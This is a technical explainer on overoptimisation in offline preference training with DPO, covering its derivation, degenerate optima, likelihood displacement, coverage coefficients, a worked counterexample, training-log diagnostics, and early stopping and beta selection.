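# Regularisers against overoptimisation in offline preference training

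## Training on a fixed set of preferences, and what overoptimisation means there

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, in which developers adjust the model towards the answers people prefer when they compare two. It comes after pretraining, where the model learns to predict text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where it learns to imitate good example answers. In offline preference training, developers collect the comparisons once and train on that fixed set, without sampling and judging new answers from the model along the way. The best-known offline method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), DPO is the most widely used method for training a model directly on comparisons.

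DPO takes little compute and is fairly stable. But past some point, more training makes the model's answers worse even as the training objective keeps improving. This is called overoptimisation. The form of the objective causes it, and changing that form may fix it.

### Preference pairs and rewards

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses: a chosen response, which an annotator marked as better, and a rejected response. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collection, which contains 170,000 dialogues between a person and an assistant, each ending in two alternative replies and a label for the preferred one. The label doesn't show how much better the preferred reply was.

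The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supplies the missing size. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a numerical reward r(x, y), and that the probability of an annotator preferring a to b depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level of reward for a prompt, a fact that DPO depends on.

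Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response y. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's successive tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). Researchers call a model seen in this way a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it π(y | x). Training starts from the reference model, π_ref, which is usually the SFT model.

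The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the comparisons in two stages. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the pairs by maximum likelihood. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then samples responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

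The KL divergence in the second term is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy shifts towards responses that the reference model rarely gives. Beta sets how strongly this shift is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the distribution it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that RLHF keeps four models in memory at once, while DPO needs two.

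### DPO in three steps

DPO starts from the same objective and removes the reinforcement learning by algebra.

Step one finds the best policy for a given reward. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Now define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

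where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. In terms of π\*, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x). The constant does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π\* is the optimum. It is a reweighted reference model. A response with one unit more reward than another gains on it by a factor of e^(1/β), which is 2.7 when beta is 1 and about 22,000 when beta is 0.1.

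As a recipe this is no use, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. Step two therefore turns the formula round, taking logarithms and solving for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The intractable constant is still there, but it now depends on the prompt alone.

Step three puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the two copies of β log Z(x) cancel in the subtraction. What remains is the probability of a preference written entirely in terms of policies. Replace the unknown π\* with the policy in training, π_θ, write y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one, and maximise the likelihood of the labels. The result is the DPO loss:

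$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Minimising the DPO loss is a classification problem over pairs, with no sampling and no separate reward model. The quantity β log(π_θ/π_ref) serves as the reward and is called the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, restricting rewards to this form loses no generality, because any reward function can be put in this form by adding a term that depends only on the prompt.

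The derivation is an identity about the exact optimum. It assumes that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the reference model gives every response some probability, and that the policy can become any distribution. The identity need not hold for a neural network trained on a finite set of pairs, and the KL penalty, explicit in RLHF, is present in DPO only through the ratios. The data may not fit the theory either, since the theory assumes that the reference model wrote both responses, whereas an unknown model wrote the replies in the Helpful and Harmless collection. Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on the chosen replies and used the result as their reference model, which reduces the mismatch but does not remove it.

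### One pair in numbers

This example uses one pair of short summaries with invented log-probabilities. Beta is 0.1, which is one of the values Rafailov and colleagues tried and the setting in a sample configuration in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability before training (reference model) | −42.0 | −40.0 |
| Log-probability after training (policy) | −38.0 | −46.0 |
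| Log-ratio to the reference model | +4.0 | −6.0 |
| Implicit reward (log-ratio × 0.1) | +0.4 | −0.6 |

Before training, the policy and the reference model are the same, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. This is true even though the model assigns the rejected summary about seven times the probability of the chosen one, because the DPO loss depends only on how the policy's probabilities have changed from the reference model's. After training, the gap between the implicit rewards is 0.4 − (−0.6) = 1.0, so the modelled probability of the annotator's choice is σ(1.0) = 73% and the loss is 0.313.

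The pair's weight in the gradient of the loss has also fallen, from 0.50 to 0.27. This weight is the probability that the implicit reward gives to the wrong ordering, and it never reaches zero. The pair records only one choice by one annotator, but reducing its loss to 0.05 would require an implicit reward gap of about 3. With beta at 0.1, that means moving the log-odds between the two summaries by 30, compared with 10 so far.

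The loss depends only on the gap, so it would also be 0.313 if the chosen summary had dropped to −47 and the rejected one to −55. Both summaries would then be less likely than at the start, and the lost probability would have gone to responses outside the pair.

### Overoptimisation is not overfitting

Overoptimisation is the fall in true quality as a policy keeps improving on an imperfect learned objective. In theoretical work, true quality is J(π), the average reward of the policy's responses under the unknown reward function that governs people's preferences. The learned objective stands in for that function, as a reward model in RLHF or the implicit reward in DPO. The general idea predates language models and is known as Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

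*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured overoptimisation using a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters as an oracle in place of human judges, whose judgments are too expensive to collect throughout training runs. The oracle labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The OpenAI researchers trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimised against a proxy while tracking both scores. The oracle score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this method leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want. They also warn that reward models resemble one another, so results with a model as the judge may not carry over to human judges.

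Overoptimisation differs from ordinary overfitting, though the two can occur together. An overfitted model has matched the quirks of its training sample and does worse on new examples of the same kind. Testing on held-out pairs reveals this, and training on more pairs of the same kind helps. Overoptimisation can occur even when the reward predicts preferences on held-out pairs well. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, call it a causal or counterfactual phenomenon, because the labels record how annotators judged the responses they were shown, not how they would have judged others.

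Suppose annotators compared summaries of 20 to 60 words and usually preferred the longer one. A reward that rises with length fits these pairs, and also the held-out pairs, which come from the same source. A policy that maximises this reward writes 300-word summaries. No held-out pair contains a summary that long, so validation accuracy does not change, even though readers find the summaries too long. Gao and colleagues also use length as their example of this mechanism, and report seeing optimised models give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

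Usage of the terms "overfitting" and "overoptimisation" varies somewhat. Gao and colleagues regard overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy. The distinction is still useful in practice because a rising held-out loss can reveal overfitting, while detecting overoptimisation requires sampling from the trained policy and having a person or a trusted model judge the outputs.

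### Why a fixed data set makes it harder

In online training, developers can correct this by sampling from the current policy, collecting labels on those samples and retraining the reward model, so the data keep up with the policy as it changes. Labellers would then see the 300-word summaries and reject them. Gao and colleagues roughly estimate that splitting the same total drift into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, raises the final oracle score by an amount proportional to the logarithm of k. The estimate rests on simplifying assumptions that they did not test, and it must fail once the rounds become very short. Huang and colleagues take the success of online methods as support for their counterfactual reading, but concede that fresh feedback is costly and in many settings impractical to get.

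Offline DPO has no such repair, nor does it have the weaker safeguard of sampling from the policy during training. RLHF with a frozen reward model does sample from the policy, so the penalty applies to the policy's own responses and a person can read them. A DPO run computes probabilities only for responses already in the data, so the policy can shift towards very different responses that no term in the loss measures directly.

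At first it was unclear whether this did harm in practice. Rafailov and colleagues ended their 2023 paper by asking how overoptimisation would appear in direct preference training, and whether a slight late dip in their own dialogue results was an example. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and two related methods.

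How much a remedy can achieve depends on why quality is lost. Huang and colleagues consider two explanations. The preference pairs may contain too little information because they cover too few of the possible responses, in which case no algorithm can avoid the problem. Or existing algorithms may waste information that the pairs do contain. Huang and colleagues argue for the second explanation, based on earlier theory about offline reinforcement learning. In that theory, a learner that follows the principle of pessimism values each policy by the worst case the data still allow. Such a learner can provably compete with the best policy that the data cover well. Pessimism can only keep the policy from moving probability onto unjudged responses without evidence, and cannot reveal which of those responses are good.

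Five remedies are meant to supply that caution at different points in the procedure. Early stopping leaves the DPO loss unchanged and ends the run, or picks a saved checkpoint, before quality declines. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) adds an SFT term, the negative log-likelihood of selected responses (typically the chosen ones), which penalises the policy for making them less likely. Huang and colleagues change the logarithm in DPO's loss so that the loss carries a chi-squared penalty, which limits drift away from the data more effectively than KL does. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) trains the policy on the scores of reward models, and using several of them reduces dependence on any one. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) updates the reference model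 during training, either by blending the policy's weights into it or by replacing it with a copy of the policy at set intervals.

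## What goes wrong when the built-in KL penalty is the only restraint

In plain DPO, beta is the only setting that adjusts the built-in KL penalty. This penalty can fail to prevent two problems, degeneracy and poor coverage. In degeneracy, the loss has no finite optimum, so training keeps pushing chosen and rejected responses apart and may lower the probability of both. With poor coverage, the learned reward fits the pairs as well as any reward could, but it is wrong about responses outside the pairs. More labels on the same pairs would fix degeneracy but not poor coverage, so it matters which problem is affecting a run.

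### A loss with no finite optimum

Fisch and colleagues prove the degeneracy for a simple case in which no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for every response. The DPO loss on pair i is −log σ(Δᵢ), where Δᵢ is the gap between the implicit rewards of its two responses.

Because the pairs have nothing in common, training can change one pair's gap without changing the others. The loss on each pair keeps falling as its gap grows, and approaches zero only as the gap goes to infinity. The reference probabilities are fixed and no probability can exceed one, so the gap can go to infinity only if the rejected response's probability goes to zero.

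This argument does not require the chosen response to become more likely. Fisch and colleagues conclude that a policy minimises the loss exactly when it gives zero probability to every rejected response and more than zero to every chosen one. A chosen response's probability can be as small as a billionth, so nearly all the probability may go to responses that appear nowhere in the data.

For example, suppose the reference model assigns a probability of 30% to the chosen response, 20% to the rejected response, and 50% to all other responses together, with beta at 0.1. A policy that assigns 90% to the chosen response and 0.09% to the rejected response has a DPO loss of 0.42. Another policy assigns 0.1% to the chosen response and one in a billion to the rejected response, which leaves 99.9% for responses that no annotator judged. Its loss is lower, at 0.23, even though it almost never gives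 the chosen response.

This happens because a single label gives little information about how strong a preference is. Maximum likelihood treats one annotator's choice as a preference that holds 100% of the time, and under the Bradley-Terry model only an infinite reward difference produces such a preference. If 100 annotators had judged the same pair and 73 had made the same choice, the loss would be lowest at a reward difference of about 1.

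Raising beta doesn't remove the problem. Fisch and colleagues write that beta can limit the speed of the descent but "cannot alter the final destination". With a larger beta, a smaller shift in the log-odds is enough to reach a given loss. A loss of 0.05 takes a shift of 30 at a beta of 0.1, but only 3 at a beta of 1. The gradient is then small, but it still pushes the log-odds in the same direction.

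Fisch and colleagues think their theorem's assumptions are closer to practice than they look, because most data sets have one or a few labels per pair and most models have far more parameters than there are pairs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues reached a similar result from slightly different assumptions. But a real run ends after a few passes through the data, long before any gap becomes infinite. The theorem also doesn't establish which of the optimal policies gradient descent approaches, and some of them are good.

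### Why chosen responses lose probability

Under the theorem's assumptions, gradient descent is fairly harmless. With a single pair and a policy that has one logit (an unnormalised log-probability) per response, each step raises the logit of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected response by the same amount. The chosen response can therefore only become more likely. If chosen responses lose probability in practice, the cause must be something the theorem doesn't cover.

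The missing ingredient is that a neural network uses the same parameters for every response. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of log π(y_w) and log π(y_l) with respect to those shared parameters. A small DPO step moves the parameters in the direction g_w − g_l. To first order, the two log-probabilities then change in proportion to

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \propto g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

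A small gradient step on a preference pair changes the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses in proportion to ‖g_w − g_l‖², where g_w and g_l are the gradients of those two log-probabilities. This quantity is positive unless the gradients are equal, so the gap widens and the loss falls even if the chosen response becomes less likely. The chosen response becomes less likely whenever g_w · g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖², which can happen when the two gradients point in nearly the same direction and g_l is longer.

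Suppose the gradient of the chosen log-probability has length 10 and the gradient of the rejected one has length 12. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, the chosen log-probability changes by +40 units and the rejected one by −84. If the cosine is 0.9, the changes are −8 and −36. In the second case both responses become less likely, but the loss still improves because the rejected log-probability falls more.

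Similar responses tend to have similar gradients, since they depend on the same parameters in much the same way. Consistent with this, *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses both drop sharply after DPO, on training and test data. It identifies the similarity of the two responses as an important cause, and links that similarity to how developers now generate preference data. Fisch and colleagues also saw both likelihoods fall in their own runs, while KL divergence from the reference model rose. Their analysis of a simplified bag-of-words model also predicts that the likelihoods fall faster when the two responses are similar.

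In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the phenomenon likelihood displacement. The preference loss falls steadily while the log-probabilities of the preferred responses decrease. They found it even when training on a single prompt with one-token responses. Two different tokens have no wording in common, so overlap in wording cannot be the whole explanation, and the responses must also interact through the network's internal representations.

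Displacement isn't always harmful. Razin and colleagues call it benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, for example because they mean the same thing. They call it catastrophic when those responses are much worse, and in some of their experiments the responses that gained probability had the opposite meaning. For example, if the chosen answer is "No", a shift towards "Not really" does little damage, but a shift towards "Yes" teaches the policy the opposite answer. Some fall in the chosen responses' probability is also expected when developers have fine-tuned the reference model on them, because that training raised the probability of those exact wordings. A falling chosen log-probability is therefore a reason to check what the policy now writes, but it doesn't prove harm on its own.

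### The coverage coefficient

Poor coverage can ruin a policy even when every reward is finite and every label is correct. To measure it, offline reinforcement learning uses a coverage coefficient. Huang and colleagues define it as

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

with the average also running over prompts. The reference model itself has a coefficient of 1. A policy that always gives one response, to which the reference model gives probability p, has a coefficient of 1/p. The same formula applies to a policy that samples from the reference model and keeps only the best fraction p of its responses: keeping the best half gives a coefficient of 2, and keeping the best tenth gives 10.

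This ratio matters because the preference pairs come from the reference model, at least in the theory. A reward learned from them will be accurate on average over the reference model's responses, but the policy gives different responses. Write e(y) for the error of the learned reward on response y. Reweighting the average and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|e(y)|\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\,|e(y)|\right] \le \sqrt{C^{\pi} \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e(y)^2\big]}$$

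The second factor under the root is the mean squared error on the kind of response that annotators saw, and it shrinks as the data set grows. The coverage coefficient limits how much larger the error can become when the policy moves elsewhere. (Huang and colleagues apply the inequality to differences in reward between two responses, since comparisons don't fix the absolute level.)

Theorists use this coefficient to state what an algorithm can promise. An algorithm has a single-policy guarantee if, for any comparison policy π\*, its output π̂ satisfies a bound of roughly this form:

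$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*} \log |\Pi|}{n}}$$

Here J is true quality, n is the number of pairs, |Π| is the number of policies the algorithm can choose from, and the bound omits constants that depend on the size of the rewards. The only coverage that appears in the bound is that of the comparison policy. Matching the best tenth of the reference model's responses to a given accuracy takes about five times as many pairs as matching the best half. The reference model can serve as the comparison policy, with a coefficient of 1, so with enough pairs the trained policy cannot be much worse than the model it started from.

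An all-policy guarantee replaces C^{π\*} with the largest coefficient of any policy in Π. For a language model, this coefficient can be enormous. The chosen summary in the earlier worked pair had a reference log-probability of −42, so a policy that always wrote it would have a coefficient of about 10^18. A bound that depends on such policies is useless, even if a good policy lies close to the data.

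Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that DPO's performance scales with all-policy coverage in the special case of policies that are linear in known features. By this standard, the KL penalty is no improvement on a greedy algorithm, which maximises the learned reward with no penalty and, they note, also achieves an all-policy guarantee.

### Four responses and ten pairs

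Huang and colleagues built a small example, with one prompt and four possible responses, in which this weakness does real damage. Their construction works for any number of pairs n, and the figures below are for n = 10.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: common and decent | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second: rare and good | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Third: rare and bad | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
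| Fourth: common and worthless | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The reference model has a true quality of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.30. A policy that always gave the decent response would score 0.5 and have a coverage coefficient of only 2. One that always gave the good response would score 1 and have a coefficient of 20.

The reference model generates the data by writing both responses in each of ten pairs, 20 responses in all. Each has a 90% chance of being one of the two common responses, so the chance that neither rare response appears is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The example concerns this case. It remains about as likely in larger data sets, because the construction makes the rare responses rarer as the number of pairs, n, grows. With 100 pairs, each rare response has a probability of 0.5%, and the chance that neither appears is 13%.

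The learner has two candidate reward functions, the true one and a mirror image that swaps the scores of the good and bad responses. Pairs that contain only the decent and worthless responses fit both functions equally well, so maximum likelihood ends in a tie. Huang and colleagues assume the learner then picks the mirror image, which gives the learned rewards in the table.

The 12% understates how often the learner could go wrong, because preference labels are noisy. Suppose the good response appears once, in a pair with the decent response. Their true rewards differ by 0.5, so the annotator prefers the decent one 38% of the time. If that happens and no other pair contains a rare response, the label makes the wrong reward function fit the data strictly better than the right one.

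DPO then returns the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β), as in the first step of its derivation. With beta at 0.1, the weights before rescaling are:

- decent: 0.5 × e^5 = 74.2
- good: 0.05 × e^0 = 0.05
- bad: 0.05 × e^10 = 1,101.3
- worthless: 0.4 × e^0 = 0.4

The total is 1,176, so the bad response receives 93.7% of the probability and the decent response 6.3%. True quality is 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the reference model. Training raises the share of the model's responses on which the learned reward is wrong from 10% to 94%.

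The same calculation at other values of beta gives the following results:

| Beta | Decent | Good | Bad | Worthless | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.400 | 0.30 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.585 | 0.035 | 0.096 | 0.284 | 0.39 | 0.328 |
| 0.56 | 0.620 | 0.025 | 0.151 | 0.203 | 0.46 | 0.335 |
| 0.3 | 0.588 | 0.011 | 0.312 | 0.089 | 0.61 | 0.305 |
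| 0.2 | 0.436 | 0.004 | 0.532 | 0.029 | 0.75 | 0.222 |
| 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.937 | 0.000 | 0.97 | 0.032 |

As beta falls, the learned reward keeps rising, while the true reward rises slightly and then collapses. The true reward peaks at only 0.335, when beta is about 0.56, whereas always giving the decent response would earn 0.5. When beta is below about 0.29, the trained policy is worse than the reference model. No single beta works well because the penalty must be weak enough for the policy to learn from the data to avoid the worthless response, but strong enough to keep it from the bad response, which the data contain no information about.

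The KL penalty is too weak for the second job because it grows only logarithmically as a response becomes rarer under the reference model. Moving all probability onto a response with reference probability p incurs a penalty of β log(1/p). With β at 0.1, the penalty for the bad response is 0.30, while the learned reward would rise by 0.70. Even if the response had a reference probability of one in a million, the penalty would be only 1.4, although the coverage coefficient would be a million. Adding an SFT term does not change the outcome in this example, but chi-PO, at the same small β, makes the decent response more likely than it was under the reference model.

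The example also produces likelihood displacement without any infinite reward. In a pair where the decent response beat the worthless one, the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 2.1 and that of the rejected response by 7.1. Multiplying the difference of 5.0 by a beta of 0.1 gives the learned reward gap of 0.5. Huang and colleagues attribute the displacement to the restricted set of rewards, which lets the algorithm extrapolate incorrectly to responses outside the data.

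### How much the example proves

Three features of the example favour its conclusion. The policy can be only one of two distributions, the rare responses are missing from the data, and the tie goes against the learner. If the tie had gone the other way, DPO with a beta of 0.1 would have put 93.7% of its probability on the good response and scored 0.97. If a fair coin broke the tie, DPO would score 0.50 on average, the same as always giving the decent response. The example shows that small-beta DPO takes a large gamble on responses nobody judged, but it doesn't show that DPO loses on average.

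With language, there is reason to expect worse than even odds. The example has one good rare response for each bad one, but most of the text that a competent model almost never writes is poor. If a learned reward errs in both directions across a huge number of such responses, the highest-scoring ones will mostly be those it overrates, and a policy with a small beta shifts probability towards them. The errors can also repeat across prompts. A reward that overrates long responses does so everywhere, so its errors don't average out.

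In the one-prompt version, Huang and colleagues prove that DPO's shortfall stays above a constant, however large n is, whenever beta is at most 1/(2 log n), which is 0.217 for n = 10. A larger beta avoids this collapse, so they add a second prompt on which a larger beta does badly. Only one response to that prompt has any reward, which is small but can be learned from the data. Exploiting a small difference in reward requires a small beta. With both prompts, a small beta loses a fixed amount on the first, and any larger beta loses at least an amount proportional to 1/log n on the second.

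These lower bounds hold with a probability of at least 6%, again with the tie broken adversarially. Halving a shortfall that shrinks like 1/log n requires squaring the number of pairs, for example from a thousand to a million. At the usual statistical rate of 1/√n, halving the error requires four times as many pairs.

A pessimistic learner handles the tie by valuing each policy at the lower of its two possible scores. Always giving the good response scores 1 under one reward function and 0 under the other, as does always giving the bad response, so both policies have a value of 0. Always giving the decent response scores 0.5 under both, and no policy has a higher worst case. DPO's policy at a beta of 0.1 has a worst case of 0.03. The pessimistic learner gives up the chance of scoring 0.97 in return for the same score under either reward function.

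This takes a few lines of arithmetic with two reward functions, but for a language model, the set of rewards that fit the data is far too large to search. According to Huang and colleagues, the general pessimistic algorithms from reinforcement learning theory can't be applied directly to models this large without losing their guarantees or relying on unrealistic assumptions.

### Reading a training log

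DPO training code can record the loss, the implicit reward gap, and the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses with little extra computation, because it already calculates them during training. Measuring loss and accuracy on held-out pairs takes an additional pass through the model, and estimating the KL divergence over the policy's own responses requires sampling. The analysis above implies that each of the two failures produces a different pattern in these measurements, although both can occur in the same run.

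| Quantity | Degeneracy | Poor coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Keeps falling towards zero | Levels off where label noise stops it |
| Implicit reward gap on training pairs | Keeps growing | Levels off |
| Loss on held-out pairs | Rises as the gaps become too large | Stays close to the training loss |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | Can stay steady | Stays steady |
| Chosen log-probability | Often falls | Can fall |
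| KL divergence on sampled responses | Rises | Rises |

The held-out loss is the most useful sign of degeneracy. Suppose annotators would prefer the chosen response in each held-out pair 73% of the time. The expected loss is then lowest, at 0.58, when the gap is 1. If training pushes the gap to 5, the expected loss rises to 1.35, about twice the 0.693 of an untrained policy. Accuracy stays at 73% because the ordering of the two responses hasn't changed, so someone tracking only accuracy would miss the problem.

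Poor coverage is almost undetectable in anything computed from pairs. In the four-response example, the wrong reward function and the right one have exactly the same training loss. They also agree on 81% of new pairs from the reference model, the share with no rare response. Every trained policy in the table of beta values also has the same loss, although their true quality ranges from 0.03 to 0.335.

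The remaining option is to use the policy's own samples. Someone running the training can generate a few hundred responses to held-out prompts, compute log π − log π_ref for each, and average the results to estimate the KL divergence. Averaging the ratios π/π_ref would estimate the coverage coefficient, but for long responses a few huge values dominate that average, so the logarithms are more reliable to track.

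A high KL divergence shows that the policy has moved away from the data, but not whether the move was a mistake. In the example with beta at 0.1, the divergence is 2.6 whether the tie breaks the wrong way, where true quality is 0.03, or the right way, where it is 0.97. Telling these cases apart requires judging the samples themselves.

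## Stopping early and setting beta

The simplest remedies keep the DPO loss and adjust only the stopping point and beta. The two settings interact, because a policy trained with a small beta can drift further from the reference model in the same number of steps. Both are easy to change, so a new loss is worth adopting only if it beats plain DPO with a well-chosen beta and checkpoint.

### One epoch of summarisation

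The original measurement comes from a 2024 paper on scaling laws by Rafailov and colleagues. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 92,000 preference pairs. They first gave each model supervised fine-tuning on the same task, then ran preference training for one epoch (one pass through the pairs). They tested seven values of beta and saved four intermediate checkpoints per run.

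They compared three losses, which differ only in what they do with the implicit reward gap Δ between the chosen and rejected responses:

| Method | Loss on one pair | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(Δ) | Pushes it up without limit |
| IPO (identity preference optimisation) | (Δ − 1)² | Pulls it towards 1 from either side |
| SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) | max(0, 1 − Δ) | Pushes it up to 1, then stops |

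For each of 256 held-out posts, GPT-4 Turbo compared the model's summary with the human-written one in the data set, shown in random order. The win rate was the share of posts for which it chose the model's summary.

For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence from the reference model grew. The runs with the weakest constraint on drift did best after about 25% of the epoch and then got worse while their KL divergence kept rising. At a batch size of 128, that is only about 180 steps, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. The true peak may have come earlier, since there were so few checkpoints.

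Model size made a large difference. Under the same settings, the 1B model drifted furthest and began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the 6.9B model was less prone to overoptimisation. IPO kept KL divergence lower than the other two losses did, and the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Rafailov and colleagues found the same general trend for DPO and SLiC with a different model, Gemma 2 2B, on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data.

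SLiC did about as badly as DPO, even though its loss stops widening the gap for a pair once the gap reaches 1. SLiC therefore doesn't have the infinite optimum that makes DPO degenerate, so gaps that grow without limit can't fully explain the decline.

### The shape of the curve

Rafailov and colleagues fitted their win rates with a formula that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning:

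$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here a and b are fitted constants, and b is unrelated to DPO's beta. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d\* = exp(a/b − 1). If R is the gain over the reference model, a policy keeps a share u(1 − log u) of the best possible gain, where u = d/d\*.

The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula. The table shows what the formula and the quadratic in d imply, assuming the quadratic also starts from zero gain.

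| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Gain kept, fitted formula | Gain kept, quadratic in d |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% | 75% |
| One half | 95% | 91% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 92% | 83% |
| Four times | 61% | 0% |

The two curves decline at different rates. Under both, stopping at half the ideal KL divergence does less harm than stopping at double, so a developer who is unsure should choose the earlier checkpoint. Developers can't use either curve to locate the peak in advance, because the constants vary with the model and the data.

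### Longer runs and larger models

A quarter of an epoch is not always the right point to stop. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of instructions with responses from many different language models. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. They report this for every base model they tried, including three with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion, but they give details about the curves only for the smaller ones.

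Other runs lasted several epochs without visible harm. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) describe in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* how Zephyr, an open 7B model, was trained with three epochs of DPO on UltraFeedback. Zephyr's developers noticed overfitting but found that it did not hurt performance, and they kept the final checkpoint. The developers of Tulu 2, another open model, adopted the same recipe.

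In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), two 14B models trained with DPO to forecast real events levelled off only at the fourth and fifth epochs, with beta at 0.1. The plateau may have come late because the models generated the training responses themselves, so the data covered the kind of text they write, and because the labels came from how events turned out instead of from an annotator's taste. The run also trained only a low-rank adapter (a small set of added weights), which may slow the drift.

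The amount of training before the peak therefore varies by a factor of ten or more across these studies, which also differ in data, learning rate and the share of weights trained. Larger Pythia models degraded less, but this doesn't show that the problem disappears with size. Rafailov and colleagues stopped at 6.9B because they lacked computing power, and none of these studies tested a model larger than 34B.

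### What stopping does to the reward gap

Consider a separable pair, one whose label nothing else in the data contradicts. Let η be the learning rate, and let g_w and g_l be the log-probability gradients from the analysis of likelihood displacement. A step of plain gradient descent on the DPO loss changes the implicit reward gap by approximately

$$\Delta_{t+1} - \Delta_t = \kappa\, \sigma(-\Delta_t), \qquad \kappa = \eta\, \beta^2\, \|g_w - g_l\|^2$$

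The factor σ(−Δ) is the pair's weight in the gradient, which shrinks as the gap grows. If κ stays constant and the steps are small, the solution starting from a gap of zero is

$$\Delta + e^{\Delta} = 1 + \kappa t$$

For large t, the gap is therefore close to log(κt). Reaching a gap of 3 takes about 8 times as many steps as reaching a gap of 1, and reaching a gap of 5 takes about 56 times as many. Stopping early keeps the gap finite, but DPO's optimum is still at an infinite gap.

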